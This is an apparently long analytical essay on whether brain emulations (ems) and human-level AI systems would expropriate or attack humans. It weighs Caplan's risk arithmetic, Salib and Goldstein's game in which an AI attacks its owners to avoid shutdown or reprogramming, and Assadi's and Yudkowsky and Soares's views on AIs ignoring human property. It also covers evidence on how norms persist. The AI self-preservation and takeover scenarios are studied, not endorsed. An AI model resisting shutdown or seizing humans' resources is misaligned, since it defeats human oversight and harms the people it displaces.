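Caplan objects that ems would have far too many opportunities to change their minds. In his review, he says that ems experience millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, meaning taking its property by force, he puts the chance per human year at around 40 per cent. He doesn't give the number of generations, but 100 produces his answer. Humans keep their property through one generation with probability 0.995, so the chance that they lose it within 100 is

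1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39.

Over two years, the chance is 63 per cent.

The yearly chance depends heavily on the number of generations. At 1,000 times human speed, an em lives 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, so 100 generations would last ten subjective years each. If a generation is instead the month-long working life that Hanson described on the podcast, there are 12 in a year, and the yearly chance falls to about 6 per cent.

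The 0.5 per cent is a guess, and nobody can make a better one. With 100 generations in a year, the risk per generation would have to be about one in 10,000 to bring the yearly chance down to 1 per cent. No human legal system has lasted long enough for anyone to measure a risk that small.

Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant and that each generation decides independently. The table shows the effect of changing those assumptions, using invented rates of change. In every row the first generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humans.

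| How the risk behaves | Chance of expropriation within 100 generations |
|---|---|
| It stays at 0.5% | 39.4% |
| It falls by 1% of its current level each generation | 27.2% |
| It falls by 5% of its current level each generation | 9.5% |
| It rises by 1% of its current level each generation | 57.5% |
| There is a 5% chance that ems are a dangerous kind, with a risk of 10% in every generation, and otherwise the risk is zero | 5.0% |

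The risk might fall because humans own a shrinking share of wealth, or because each generation sees its predecessors prosper under secure property. If it falls by 5 per cent a generation, the total chance never rises much above 9.5 per cent, however many generations follow. But the risk would rise if later generations noticed that humans never fight back, or heard from their elders that the humans' claims were always a formality.

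In the last row, generations don't decide independently. Ems copied from the same few people and trained in the same institutions would probably tend to make the same choice, so restraint by the first fifty generations would be good evidence that the fifty-first would show restraint too. The average risk in the first generation is the same as Caplan's, yet the risk over 100 generations is about an eighth of his. The risk therefore needn't be as high as his 40 per cent, but even in the most favourable row, humans have a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything.

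Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said he had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would be retirees, but could offer few guarantees and could say little about what would follow the em era, which he expects to last a year or two. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan asked again, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's later summary of their dispute, covers economic growth, docility and slavery but not the sum.

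Caplan thinks people would choose docile workers to copy, so he doesn't expect ems to rob anyone. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that robot-like minds would leave humans in charge, but that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. His warning applies to faithful copies of ordinary people, since they are human-like.

In *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a post for Scientific American, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, calls it "too optimistic" to think that humans could live on their investments, because very clever uploads should find a way to take the income. He doesn't say how, but they might be able to do it legally, by taxing idle wealth, charging humans for protecting it, or selling them investments that no human could understand. A levy of 1 per cent of human wealth in each of 100 generations would leave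 37 per cent of it, if the wealth earned nothing.

Hanson could accept some loss of this kind. He estimates that the em economy would double every month, so investments that kept pace would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Humans could then lose most of their share of total wealth and still become much richer. Caplan thinks growth that fast is wildly implausible. Without it, slow, legal losses could leave humans almost as poor as theft would.

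### Trade as an alternative to conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a similar argument about artificial minds that companies design from scratch. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. The owner wants to switch off or reprogram such a system because a replacement with more suitable goals would be worth more. The system has reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once it is off. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side can either attack the other to disable it permanently or leave it alone.

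| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

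Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while owners can still make them work. They suppose that an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The arrangement is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. But if humans became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, they would be in danger, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

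The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it obedient. That would leave them less than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone, so no division would satisfy both sides. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the victim of a breach could not sue. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. Both sides would gain from each bargain and expect more to follow, so an attacker would lose the gains from all future trade. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earns, which would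 also give it something to lose if it broke the law.

Suppose, with invented figures, that peace is worth 3,000 to each side and trade adds 100 in every year that it continues. If trade continues from one year to the next with probability δ, its expected total value is 100/(1 − δ), as in the repeated game. Attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5,000, so trade must be worth at least 2,000 for peace to be at least as good, which requires δ to be at least 0.95. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 if it attacks too and 0 if it stays peaceful. In this example trade makes peace possible, but each side also has to trust the other to choose it.

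An em whose owner can delete her is in the AI's position, and the same rights would give her a reason to keep the peace. But the argument assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans would for a long time, because of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than humans at everything may still gain by hiring them for simple work, which frees its own time for more valuable tasks.

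Comparative advantage shows that trading with humans can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than robbing them. A human who does useful work also occupies land and uses energy, and an em might get more from those resources by running another copy of herself. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the same difficulty about a powerful machine dealing with one human. Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to minds of moderate power and accept that a very powerful system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

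### Owners who rely on the system

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that human property could be safe even if human labour became worthless. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because some Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything from one state would destroy confidence in property everywhere. People who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. He cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy.

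Assadi argues that if AI systems owned property, they would be in the position of the other 49 states. Each would worry that a group willing to rob humans might rob it next. They would have this worry even if they didn't like humans or buy anything from them, which is the main difference between his argument and Salib and Goldstein's. Without rights, AI systems would have nothing to lose, and their shared grievance would make "AIs against humans" an obvious way to divide into sides. Human masters of enslaved ems would have the same reason to be afraid as slaveholders did. Assadi recalls that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, and that in 1804 Haiti's first ruler after independence ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

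Assadi says the argument fails if a single mind becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else, if AI systems can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules, or if they can agree on rules that protect only themselves. He thinks the first is unlikely, putting the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. His objection to the second is that even perfectly rational parties hide information from each other and struggle to bind their future selves. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob ice-cream sellers on beaches, even though they are far worse at coordinating than it is.

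However, the ice-cream seller and Amazon share a legal system, while the groups in the most worrying historical cases did not. Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took, and notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. He thinks President Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee from their land was a mistake even by selfish standards, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made the wars with them more costly. His clearest example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the two societies met suddenly and the gap between them was enormous. He infers that humans would be safer if digital minds joined their economy gradually.

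### Rules that leave humans out

The Cherokee case also counts against Assadi. White Americans took the Cherokee's land without losing confidence in their own title deeds. They could tell themselves that the rules had never fully covered Native Americans, so a settler in Ohio had little reason to think his own land would be taken next.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that competing AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore humans' property, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be many such systems. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that he steals from his neighbours. Humans didn't respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, that of people from other cultures.

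Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let them make the big decisions by running over a board. Nobody could say when or how the humans would take control, but it would be surprising if they didn't. Superhuman minds, they argue, would have similarly little reason to keep respecting much slower humans' ownership of most of the Earth. They add that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, so they wouldn't need to judge an AI's character by whether it robbed humans. Assadi is less sure that AIs could do this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Copied brains would probably be at least as hard to read.

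Comparing humans to mice fits badly at first, because mice can't sign contracts or understand a court order. An em also remembers having been human, and her sister and her old employer may still be human. But the gap in speed could make humans look more like mice over time, and the boundary between biological and digital people would be unusually easy to see. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats a clear boundary as the main danger, because it helps conspirators guess which side everyone will take and makes robbing humans look like a special case that needn't be repeated. On this reasoning, humans should avoid separate laws and courts for ems, and should welcome friendships, joint businesses and partly digital people that make the boundary harder to draw.

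The number of independent parties matters too. Millions of ems with different interests would find it hard to plot in secret. But if three lineages held most of the power and the members of each trusted one another, agreement among the three might be enough.

Much of this reasoning would also apply to minds that never cared about humans. Ems would start out caring somewhat, because a faithful copy inherits a norm against stealing and some concern for its victims. But in the promise-keeping model, a large enough penalty keeps an em honest even if her care and norm commitment have both fallen to zero. Ems who had stopped caring about humans could therefore leave human property alone for many subjective centuries, but only while robbery remained dangerous for them. If one lineage became stronger than all the others combined, or ems agreed that property law covered only digital people, humans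 would be protected only by whatever goodwill had survived. Humans could learn little about how much goodwill remained from the ems' respect for property. They could learn more by watching how ems treated people the law already failed to protect, such as unregistered copies.

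## How long norms outlast the conditions that formed them

A faithful copy's goodwill towards biological humans would have formed in human conditions, which ems would no longer share. In one long-standing view, moral codes follow the economy because people come to approve of whatever their way of making a living requires. If so, human norms would last only until the em economy produced its own. However, several well-known studies report norms lasting for centuries after the events that produced them.

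### Foragers, farmers and poor ems

Hanson thinks that moral codes follow the economy. In *Forager, Farmer Morals*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he contrasts the codes of foragers and farmers. Foragers live in small bands of near equals, and their instincts suit that life. Their rules mostly restrain people who put themselves ahead of the band by boasting, refusing to share or attacking companions. Farming requires behaviour that comes less naturally, such as not eating the seed corn in a hungry spring. Farmers therefore have extra rules against laziness, fancy food, prostitution and expensive display, and Hanson thinks they needed religion and strong social pressure to enforce them. As industry made people richer, they drifted back towards forager attitudes.

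Ems on subsistence wages would be poor again, so Hanson expects the drift to reverse. He thinks they would be relaxed about sex, which would matter only as a way to waste time, but strict about keeping their word, doing their job, obeying their boss and not stealing. They would probably be revolted by anything that risked a virus or mind theft, and be even more loyal to their lineage than farmers were to their clans. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, he adds that low incomes might make it easier to enforce norms through fear. He also suggests that religion could help ems accept deletion when a more efficient version arrives. A commenter doubts this, since religious ems might worry about damnation.

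Hanson's forecast is partly reassuring. In the promise-keeping model, poverty raised a woman's temptation to 13, and she broke her promise because her motives for keeping it totalled only 12. If poverty also raised her norm commitment from 4 to 5, she would keep it. But Hanson's list also includes obedience and loyalty, which could outweigh honesty if her boss or her lineage told her to deceive a client.

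In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson tests the historical part of his theory by asking three language models to list 100 Western cultural changes from each of four periods and label each as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes they could classify, an average of 89 per cent in the last century were towards forager ways, compared with 59 and 65 per cent in the two centuries before that and 37 per cent from 1400 to 1726. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose and labelled the changes, and they may have learned the theory from Hanson's own posts. It also covers only what happened as people grew richer. Schools, cities and contraception spread over the same period, and they wouldn't necessarily disappear if incomes fell.

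Bryan Caplan objects in his Econlib review that income and conservatism have "near-zero correlation". He says that rich people and rich societies are more liberal socially but more conservative economically, in the usual sense of "conservative". In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that he had cited studies of culture and the wealth of nations and had explained what he meant by conservatism. Caplan answered that the word would still confuse readers.

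They may both be right, because values can differ between countries without differing between rich and poor neighbours. Suppose 70 per cent of people in a poor country and 30 per cent in a rich one think children must always obey their parents, and each country's figure is the same for richer and poorer households. Income would then predict this belief well between countries but not at all within them. People would seem to be getting their values from their society rather than from their own income. If so, one poor em among prosperous neighbours might keep her old values, while a whole society of poor ems might gradually develop new ones.

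Caplan also doubts that people have changed as much as Hanson thinks, because he finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as modern ones. This is better evidence that motives have lasted than that norms have, because a modern reader can understand a Roman master's pride and fear without sharing his view of slavery.

### Morris and Korsgaard

The historian Ian Morris gives the fullest version of the economic view in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He begins with an old man he met in a Greek village in 1982. The man was riding a donkey while his wife walked behind with a heavy sack. When somebody asked why she wasn't riding, he said she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks the couple held values that had served farmers well for thousands of years.

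In Morris's account, the energy a society can capture limits how many people can live together. Population size and density affect which kinds of organisation work, and societies whose values suit their organisation outcompete the others. Foragers, who own little and move often, value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies need to coordinate labour on a large scale, so farmers accept differences of wealth, rank and sex as natural, but they tolerate less violence than foragers do. Societies that burn fossil fuels need educated workers who can move between jobs. Their members favour political equality and equality between the sexes, accept some inequality of wealth and strongly disapprove of violence.

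The tendencies he describes have exceptions. Athens gave poor male citizens the vote when nearly everyone lived by farming, and industrial Germany turned to hierarchy and mass killing in the 1930s. His mechanism is also slow, because it works largely through competition between societies. It suggests which values might eventually win in an em economy, but it gives no reason to think a particular em would quickly adopt them.

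Korsgaard's reply, printed in the same book, distinguishes the values people actually hold ("positive values") from the ones they ought to hold ("real moral values"). She argues that even if Morris has explained why farmers believed in hierarchy, he hasn't shown that it was ever right for them. She also points out that a person who values something thinks it deserves to be valued. A farmer's wife who came to believe that she accepted her husband's authority only because farms run better that way would find it hard to keep accepting it. If people believed Morris's theory, it might therefore weaken the values it explains. Morris answers that he sees no moral values beyond those people actually hold.

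The disagreement between Morris and Korsgaard matters for ems who know where their norms came from. An em might decide that her conscience suited an age of fossil fuels and is now out of date. She might also notice that obedience to owners benefits the owners, and reject it. Promise-keeping would probably survive such reflection better than obedience, since she has her own reasons to want promises kept. But neither Morris nor Korsgaard tests whether people abandon values after learning how they arose, and children of strict parents often keep rules whose origins they understand well.

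### Morality as something people can afford

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that inclusive morality, which extends concern to animals and people outside one's own group, needs favourable conditions. On their account, humans evolved a flexible moral psychology, so people develop a suspicious morality that covers only their own group when disease, raids and scarcity make strangers dangerous, but can extend moral concern to outsiders when life is safe and prosperous. Some water fleas show the same kind of flexibility, growing a protective helmet if they detect predators while they are young.

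If they are right, poverty and constant fear of viruses could narrow the range of people whom ems care about. This would fit Hanson's forecast well. An em who was strongly loyal to her lineage and horrified by contamination might pay her debts on time but feel nothing for a biological human losing his home.

How soon ems' moral range narrowed would depend on when in life conditions shape it. If it is mostly set in childhood, an em scanned from an adult who grew up in a safe, prosperous country would keep that person's moral range even in a harsh em economy. If adults continue to respond to threats, the narrowing could start at once. Buchanan and Powell stress how people develop, but they also warn that politicians can make adults less inclusive by persuading them that outsiders are dangerous, and this would presumably work on ems too.

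### Mistrust after the slave trade

Studies of persistence compare people today whose ancestors lived under different conditions. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) asks whether the historical differences lasted, whether such old data can show cause and effect, and whether culture carried the differences forward. A study can establish one of these points without establishing the others.

The best-known example comes from Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), who argue in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* that the slave trade made it dangerous to trust anyone. A missionary who interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone in the 1840s found that kidnappers had taken about 40 per cent of them and that relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent. Suspicion was a useful rule of thumb in such places, and parents may have taught it to children who no longer needed it.

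Nunn and Wantchekon used a 2005 survey of 17 countries in which about 20,000 people said how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours and others. They compared the answers with the number of slaves that traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups, relative to the group's land area. Trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in this measure. By their figures, the slave trade accounts for only about 1 per cent of the differences between people in how much they trust their neighbours.

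Mistrust might instead have come first and led some groups to sell more of their members. Nunn and Wantchekon checked for this using distance from the coast, which affected how many people slave traders took but probably had little other effect on trust, and their results held. In Asia and Europe, where this trade didn't operate, distance from the coast had no detectable relation to trust.

They also tried to separate the effect of people's inherited beliefs from the effect of their surroundings. People whose families have moved belong to an ethnic group from one place but live among the courts, officials and neighbours of another. If bad institutions caused the mistrust, the history of the place should matter, and if inherited beliefs caused it, the history of the group should matter. Both did, but the history of the group mattered at least twice as much. This is the most relevant result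 for ems, because a scan also takes a person's beliefs out of the place where they formed.

The main doubt is statistical. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so two unrelated traits can appear to be linked. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns and gave them two unrelated sets of values, each varying smoothly from place to place. The usual significance tests found a link in about 38 per cent of trials, when the correct rate was 5 per cent. Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 persistence studies from leading journals with stricter methods, and only two still showed an effect significant at the 5 per cent level. They stress that the other effects may still be real but too hard to measure with the available data. Nunn and Wantchekon adjusted for similarity between neighbouring places and their results changed little, but Conley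 and Kelly's simulations show that some standard adjustments are too weak.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. Koen Deconinck and Marijke Verpoorten confirmed it with survey data from 2008 in *Narrow and scientific replication of 'The slave trade and the origins of mistrust in Africa'*. Zanella (2025) reproduced the original figures exactly but could not reproduce some of the central findings with more recent surveys. The mistrust may be fading, or the original result may have been partly due to chance. All these studies rely on what people say about trust. The registered experiment *Historical Legacies, Slavery, and Trust*, which runs until December 2026, instead measures how many coins people send to an anonymous partner when they know whether the partner's family descends from slaves or from a raided area.

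Nunn and Wantchekon also admit that the slave trade might have removed more of the trusting people, who would have been easier to trick onto a ship. Average trust would then have fallen without anyone learning to be suspicious. Norms among ems could change in the same way if some ems were copied more than others.

### Migrants and Germans

Migrants' children offer a cleaner comparison because they grow up under the same laws as their neighbours but have parents from elsewhere. In *Trust Issues* (2014), the economist Martin Ljunge studied such children in 29 European countries. Their ancestors came from 87 countries, and those whose mothers came from more trusting countries tended to be more trusting themselves. But parents also pass on money and neighbourhoods, and people who emigrate aren't typical of their countries, so the method doesn't fully isolate the effect of culture. These children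 were also raised by people with the old norms, whereas an em arrives as an adult.

In *Corruption and Culture* (2010), Abigail Barr and Danila Serra describe an experiment closer to the em's situation. Oxford students from many countries played a game in which they could offer or accept bribes. Among undergraduates in 2005, the level of corruption in a student's home country predicted who would act corruptly, but among graduate students it did not. When Barr and Serra repeated the experiment in 2007, students who had spent longer in Britain were less likely to bribe. The students had apparently brought norms with them and gradually lost them. The diplomats in New York changed in the opposite direction, so adults can adapt to better or worse surroundings. But Oxford students are an unusual group, and those who had been in Britain longest may have differed in other ways.

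Germany spent over forty years divided between two economic systems. Dan Ariely and colleagues, in *The (True) Legacy of Two Really Existing Economic Systems* (2014), asked 259 Berliners to roll a die 40 times for up to €6. Each participant privately chose the top or the bottom of the die before rolling, so an honest group would report the higher number half the time. People with West German family backgrounds reported it about 55 per cent of the time and those with East German backgrounds about 60 per cent, so the East Germans' excess over half was roughly twice as large. People who had lived under East German socialism for longer cheated more.

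This was more than twenty years after the Berlin Wall fell, which suggests that the difference had lasted. But the study can't show whether it came from socialism itself, from shortages or from the secret police, which recruited informers and so gave people good reason to deceive one another. The two populations may also have differed from the start. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the regions differed in class and religion before the division, and about three million people left the East before the Wall went up.

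Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated how fast such a difference fades, though in political opinions rather than honesty. East Germans favoured government intervention more than West Germans, and Nunn and Wantchekon cite their estimate that this gap would take 20 to 40 years to close. About a third of the convergence came from younger people replacing older ones, and the rest from people changing their minds. Adult copies could converge only by changing their minds. If they did so at the same pace, the gap would take one and a half times as long to close, or 30 to 60 years.

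### The Kuba Kingdom

In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) found that generations of good law enforcement in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo made people less honest when nobody was enforcing the law. If people internalised the rules they live under, they should have become more honest.

In the early seventeenth century an outsider named Shyaam united villages and small chieftaincies into the Kuba Kingdom, which developed taxes, police, juries and courts of appeal. Some of its peoples had migrated to the region with the Lele, and shared a language family and a legend of common descent with them. The Lele ended up across the Kasai river, outside the kingdom, and never had a central state. An anthropologist who lived with them reported that nobody in a Lele village could give an order and expect others to obey it.

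Lowes and colleagues tested 499 people in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom, so descendants of both groups faced the same police and courts. Each participant sat alone in a tent with thirty 100-franc notes, worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, the participant privately assigned one colour to herself and the other to another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. The roll was supposed to decide who got the note. Honest participants would have given away 1,500 francs each on average, but these gave away 1,002.

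In a second game, participants divided ten notes between two envelopes and could pocket some without anyone noticing until later.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Francs given away, Kuba compared with everyone else | 88 fewer |
| Francs given away, central Kuba compared with Lele | 165 fewer |
| Stole notes in the second game, Kuba | 10.0% |
| Stole notes in the second game, everyone else | 3.8% |

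The first two figures are adjusted for age, sex and survey year. The comparison with the Lele is the most informative because the two groups had similar cultures before the kingdom existed.

Lowes and colleagues explain the result with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which teaching children to dislike cheating takes effort and parents care only about how their children behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent values having an honest child instead of a cheat at 10, and avoiding the effort of teaching at 3. If nobody enforces the rules, teaching is worthwhile. If courts already prevent 80 per cent of cheating, teaching can prevent only the remaining 20 per cent, which is worth 2, so the parent stops. The courts still prevent most of the child's cheating, but she will be more likely to cheat where the rules aren't enforced.

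Parents' answers fit this model. When asked which qualities children should learn at home, central Kuba parents chose fewer of the four that Lowes and colleagues linked to following rules, such as obedience and responsibility. The gap with the Lele was 16 percentage points. For qualities unrelated to rules, such as imagination, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The Kuba were also no less generous when they could give money away, so the kingdom seems to have weakened their respect for rules without weakening their concern for others.

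The closest comparison involves only 61 central Kuba and 44 Lele, and the gap between them, 165 francs, is less than two of the thirty notes. Allowing for sampling error, the gap could be as small as about 26 francs or as large as about 304. The evidence also comes from only one kingdom, and something else that happened to the Kuba over four centuries may explain the gap, though Lowes and colleagues checked several possibilities, including farming conditions and colonial treatment. Other research finds more honesty in countries with better institutions. Lowes and colleagues suggest that this may be because rule-abiding people are better at building states, but they accept that the Kuba case may not be typical.

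Tabellini's model suggests that complete records could weaken the norm of honesty among ems. If logs make honest conduct nearly certain, whoever trains new minds has less reason to care whether they value honesty. The weaker norm would show only on an unregistered machine or after the logging system failed. But adult copies would have learned their norms from human parents before the scan, so better enforcement couldn't undo that teaching as it did in the model.

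### Habits carried from one game to the next

Laboratory experiments, unlike historical studies, can assign incentives at random. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand first had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8 for some people, which made cooperation worthwhile, and 1/8 for others, which made cheating the better choice. Everyone then played one-shot games. Those who had played the longer games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. The effect appeared mainly in people who tended to rely on intuition, as one would expect if they had formed a habit.

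In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (2021), Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber had groups play two identical games about contributing to a common project, with an institution that enforced contributions in only one of them. Contributions generally rose in the other game too. The institution also made people expect more cooperation and become more willing to cooperate if others did, even with strangers.

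Enforcement strengthened cooperation in this game but went with weaker rule-following among the Kuba. These results don't necessarily conflict, because players who see others contribute may immediately become more optimistic, while parents who see courts working may teach their children less about following rules. In a society of ems, the optimism could appear within days, and the change in teaching could take many generations.

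Both experiments measured behaviour minutes after the incentives changed, which is too soon to show how long a habit lasts. If the effect of an old incentive halved every hour, 89 per cent of it would remain after ten minutes, compared with almost 100 per cent if it halved every hundred years. An experiment of ordinary size couldn't detect that difference, so the results fit both a habit that disappears by the next morning and one that lasts a lifetime. The participants also had no time to discover that their habit was costing them money. People who lost a little in every one-shot game for a month would probably learn to be less generous.

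### How adults keep a norm without being raised in it

Humans have to teach their norms to every child, and a norm that parents stop teaching can disappear within a few generations. A copy of an adult does not need to be taught these norms, because it already has whatever the original learned from her parents.

Norms persist through imitation as well as teaching, and adults imitate the people around them just as children do. The students in Oxford were probably influenced by seeing how other people in Britain behaved. But the first ems to run in large numbers might mostly be surrounded by their own copies. An em among copies who share her memories and habits has no established local norm to adopt, so imitation would reinforce the norms she already had. It could also spread a change quickly, since whatever persuades one copy that a rule is pointless will probably persuade the others.

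Other norms last because everyone expects everyone else to follow them. Swedes had driven on the left for over two centuries when the country switched to the right in one morning in 1967, and hardly anyone had a reason to keep driving on the left once the others stopped. Many fairness norms partly work this way. An em who returns favours because her colleagues do could stop as soon as they start charging for their time, even though her brain has been copied perfectly. Norms that depend on expectations would therefore disappear fastest, unless enough ems arrived together and kept expecting the same things of each other.

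In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn explain why some populations hold on to tradition more than others. Where the world changes little between generations, the customs that suited people's grandparents probably still work, so people can follow them instead of working out for themselves what to do, but old customs are a poor guide where it changes a lot. Giuliano and Nunn divided the years from 500 to 1900 into twenty-year generations and measured how much the climate varied from one to the next where people's ancestors lived. Descendants of people from more variable places say that tradition matters less to them, and their customs have changed more. The same pattern appeared among the children of immigrants in the United States. The link is plausible but not certain, because climate records that old are partly reconstructions and places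 with variable climates differ in other ways.

### Generations at a thousand times human speed

Giuliano and Nunn's theory implies that fast ems might have good reason to become traditional after the first great break with human conditions. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month, but for an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years. The human economy has recently doubled about every twenty years, so in subjective time the em's world would change more slowly than ours. The tradition that fast ems settled into wouldn't have to be the one they brought with them.

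Norms that last for lifetimes as such ems experience time would also last only briefly on a human calendar. Adults might need 30 to 60 years to close a gap like the one between East and West Germans, which would take these ems 11 to 22 days. The four centuries from the founding of the Kuba Kingdom to Lowes and colleagues' experiments would pass in less than five months. A norm could last longer in ems' experience than any that these studies examined and still disappear within two calendar years.

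That conversion assumes that norms fade as individuals gain experience, not as one generation replaces another, and for ems the two processes can have different effects. Suppose an em's commitment to some human norm halves every 40 subjective years and each em works for 80 before retiring. She ends with a quarter of her original commitment, having averaged 54 per cent over her career. If every replacement is copied from the original scan, each starts at 100 per cent. The average among working ems then stays at 54 per cent for as long as the practice continues, even though each em's commitment is fading.

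If each replacement is instead a copy of an em who is about to retire, the norms don't reset. The second generation starts at 25 per cent, the third at about 6 and the fourth at under 2, less than three calendar months after the first began. The rates are invented, and a fresh copy of the original might also lose her norms faster if everyone she met had already abandoned them. Still, human societies have no equivalent of using fresh copies, because they can't bring back adults who grew up under the old conditions. A fresh copy has the original's conscience, but her employer would lose the 80 years of experience that a client might be hiring her for.

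## Copying, selection and the editing of motives

An employer that needs another bookkeeper can start a fresh copy from the original scan or copy an em who has done the work for decades. It will presumably choose whichever earns it more. That choice also makes the chosen em's norms more common. If many employers choose alike, the norms of the em population can shift even if no individual em changes her mind.

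The sum is easiest in odds, meaning the number of ems of one type divided by the number of the other. Suppose that one em in a hundred will deceive a client if her employer tells her to, and that the rest refuse. The odds are 1 to 99. Suppose too that the compliant ems leave 2 per cent more copies than the scrupulous ones in every round of copying. The odds then multiply by 1.02 each round, and after n rounds they are

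1.02^n / 99.

The compliant make up half the population when the odds reach 1, which takes

n = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 4.595 / 0.0198 ≈ 232 rounds.

The table gives the number of rounds for other advantages and other shares of the population.

| Copying advantage per round | Rounds to reach 10% | Rounds to reach 50% | Rounds to reach 90% | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 481 | 921 | 1,362 | 1,843 |
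| 2% | 121 | 232 | 343 | 464 |
| 10% | 25 | 48 | 71 | 96 |

In human generations of 25 years, 232 rounds would take 5,800 years, and many other things would also change a society's morals in that time. If employers order new ems every day, 232 rounds take less than eight months. The early stages would also be easy to miss. After 50 rounds at a 2 per cent advantage, compliant ems would have grown from 1 per cent of the population to 2.6 per cent, and an interviewer who questioned the same scrupulous ems every day would notice no change in their answers.

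This assumes that copies never change type. If scrupulous colleagues won over 1 per cent of the compliant in every round, the compliant would level off at 49 per cent of the population. If they won over more than about 2 per cent, the compliant would die out, so ordinary persuasion can outweigh weak selection. The compliant copies' advantage might not stay at 2 per cent, because clients who keep meeting deceitful bookkeepers will start to pay extra for honest ones.

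### Willing workers or docile ones

The outcome then depends on which traits bring more copies. In the essay that predicts subsistence wages, Hanson says these are a willingness to work for little and to value life even when it is hard or short. He expects such traits to spread fast, partly because copying passes on values far more reliably than upbringing does, and partly because investors will seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Over many rounds of copying, he expects the ems who multiply to be those whose choices bring their lineage the best long-term return. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind, while those who make copies for companionship run short of money.

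None of this requires an em to be dishonest or unkind. But "pliable" ems should worry anyone who hopes that norms will last, since an em whose values change easily might be a good borrower but still break promises that nobody enforces.

Hanson's later book is more optimistic about the likely winners. In Oesterheld's summary, employers select for productivity, and productive people tend to be conscientious, emotionally stable and married. Employers would also favour intelligent people, who tend to be more cooperative, patient and law-abiding. Most ems would have a subjective age of around 40 to 50 or older, and 50-year-olds tend to be less keen on war than younger people. Oesterheld adds that if scanned children adapted better to the em world than adults did, ruthless countries and psychopathic parents would be the quickest to hand over their children for scanning, and psychopathy runs in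 families. The favourable correlations also come from people living in human conditions, where being cooperative usually benefits them.

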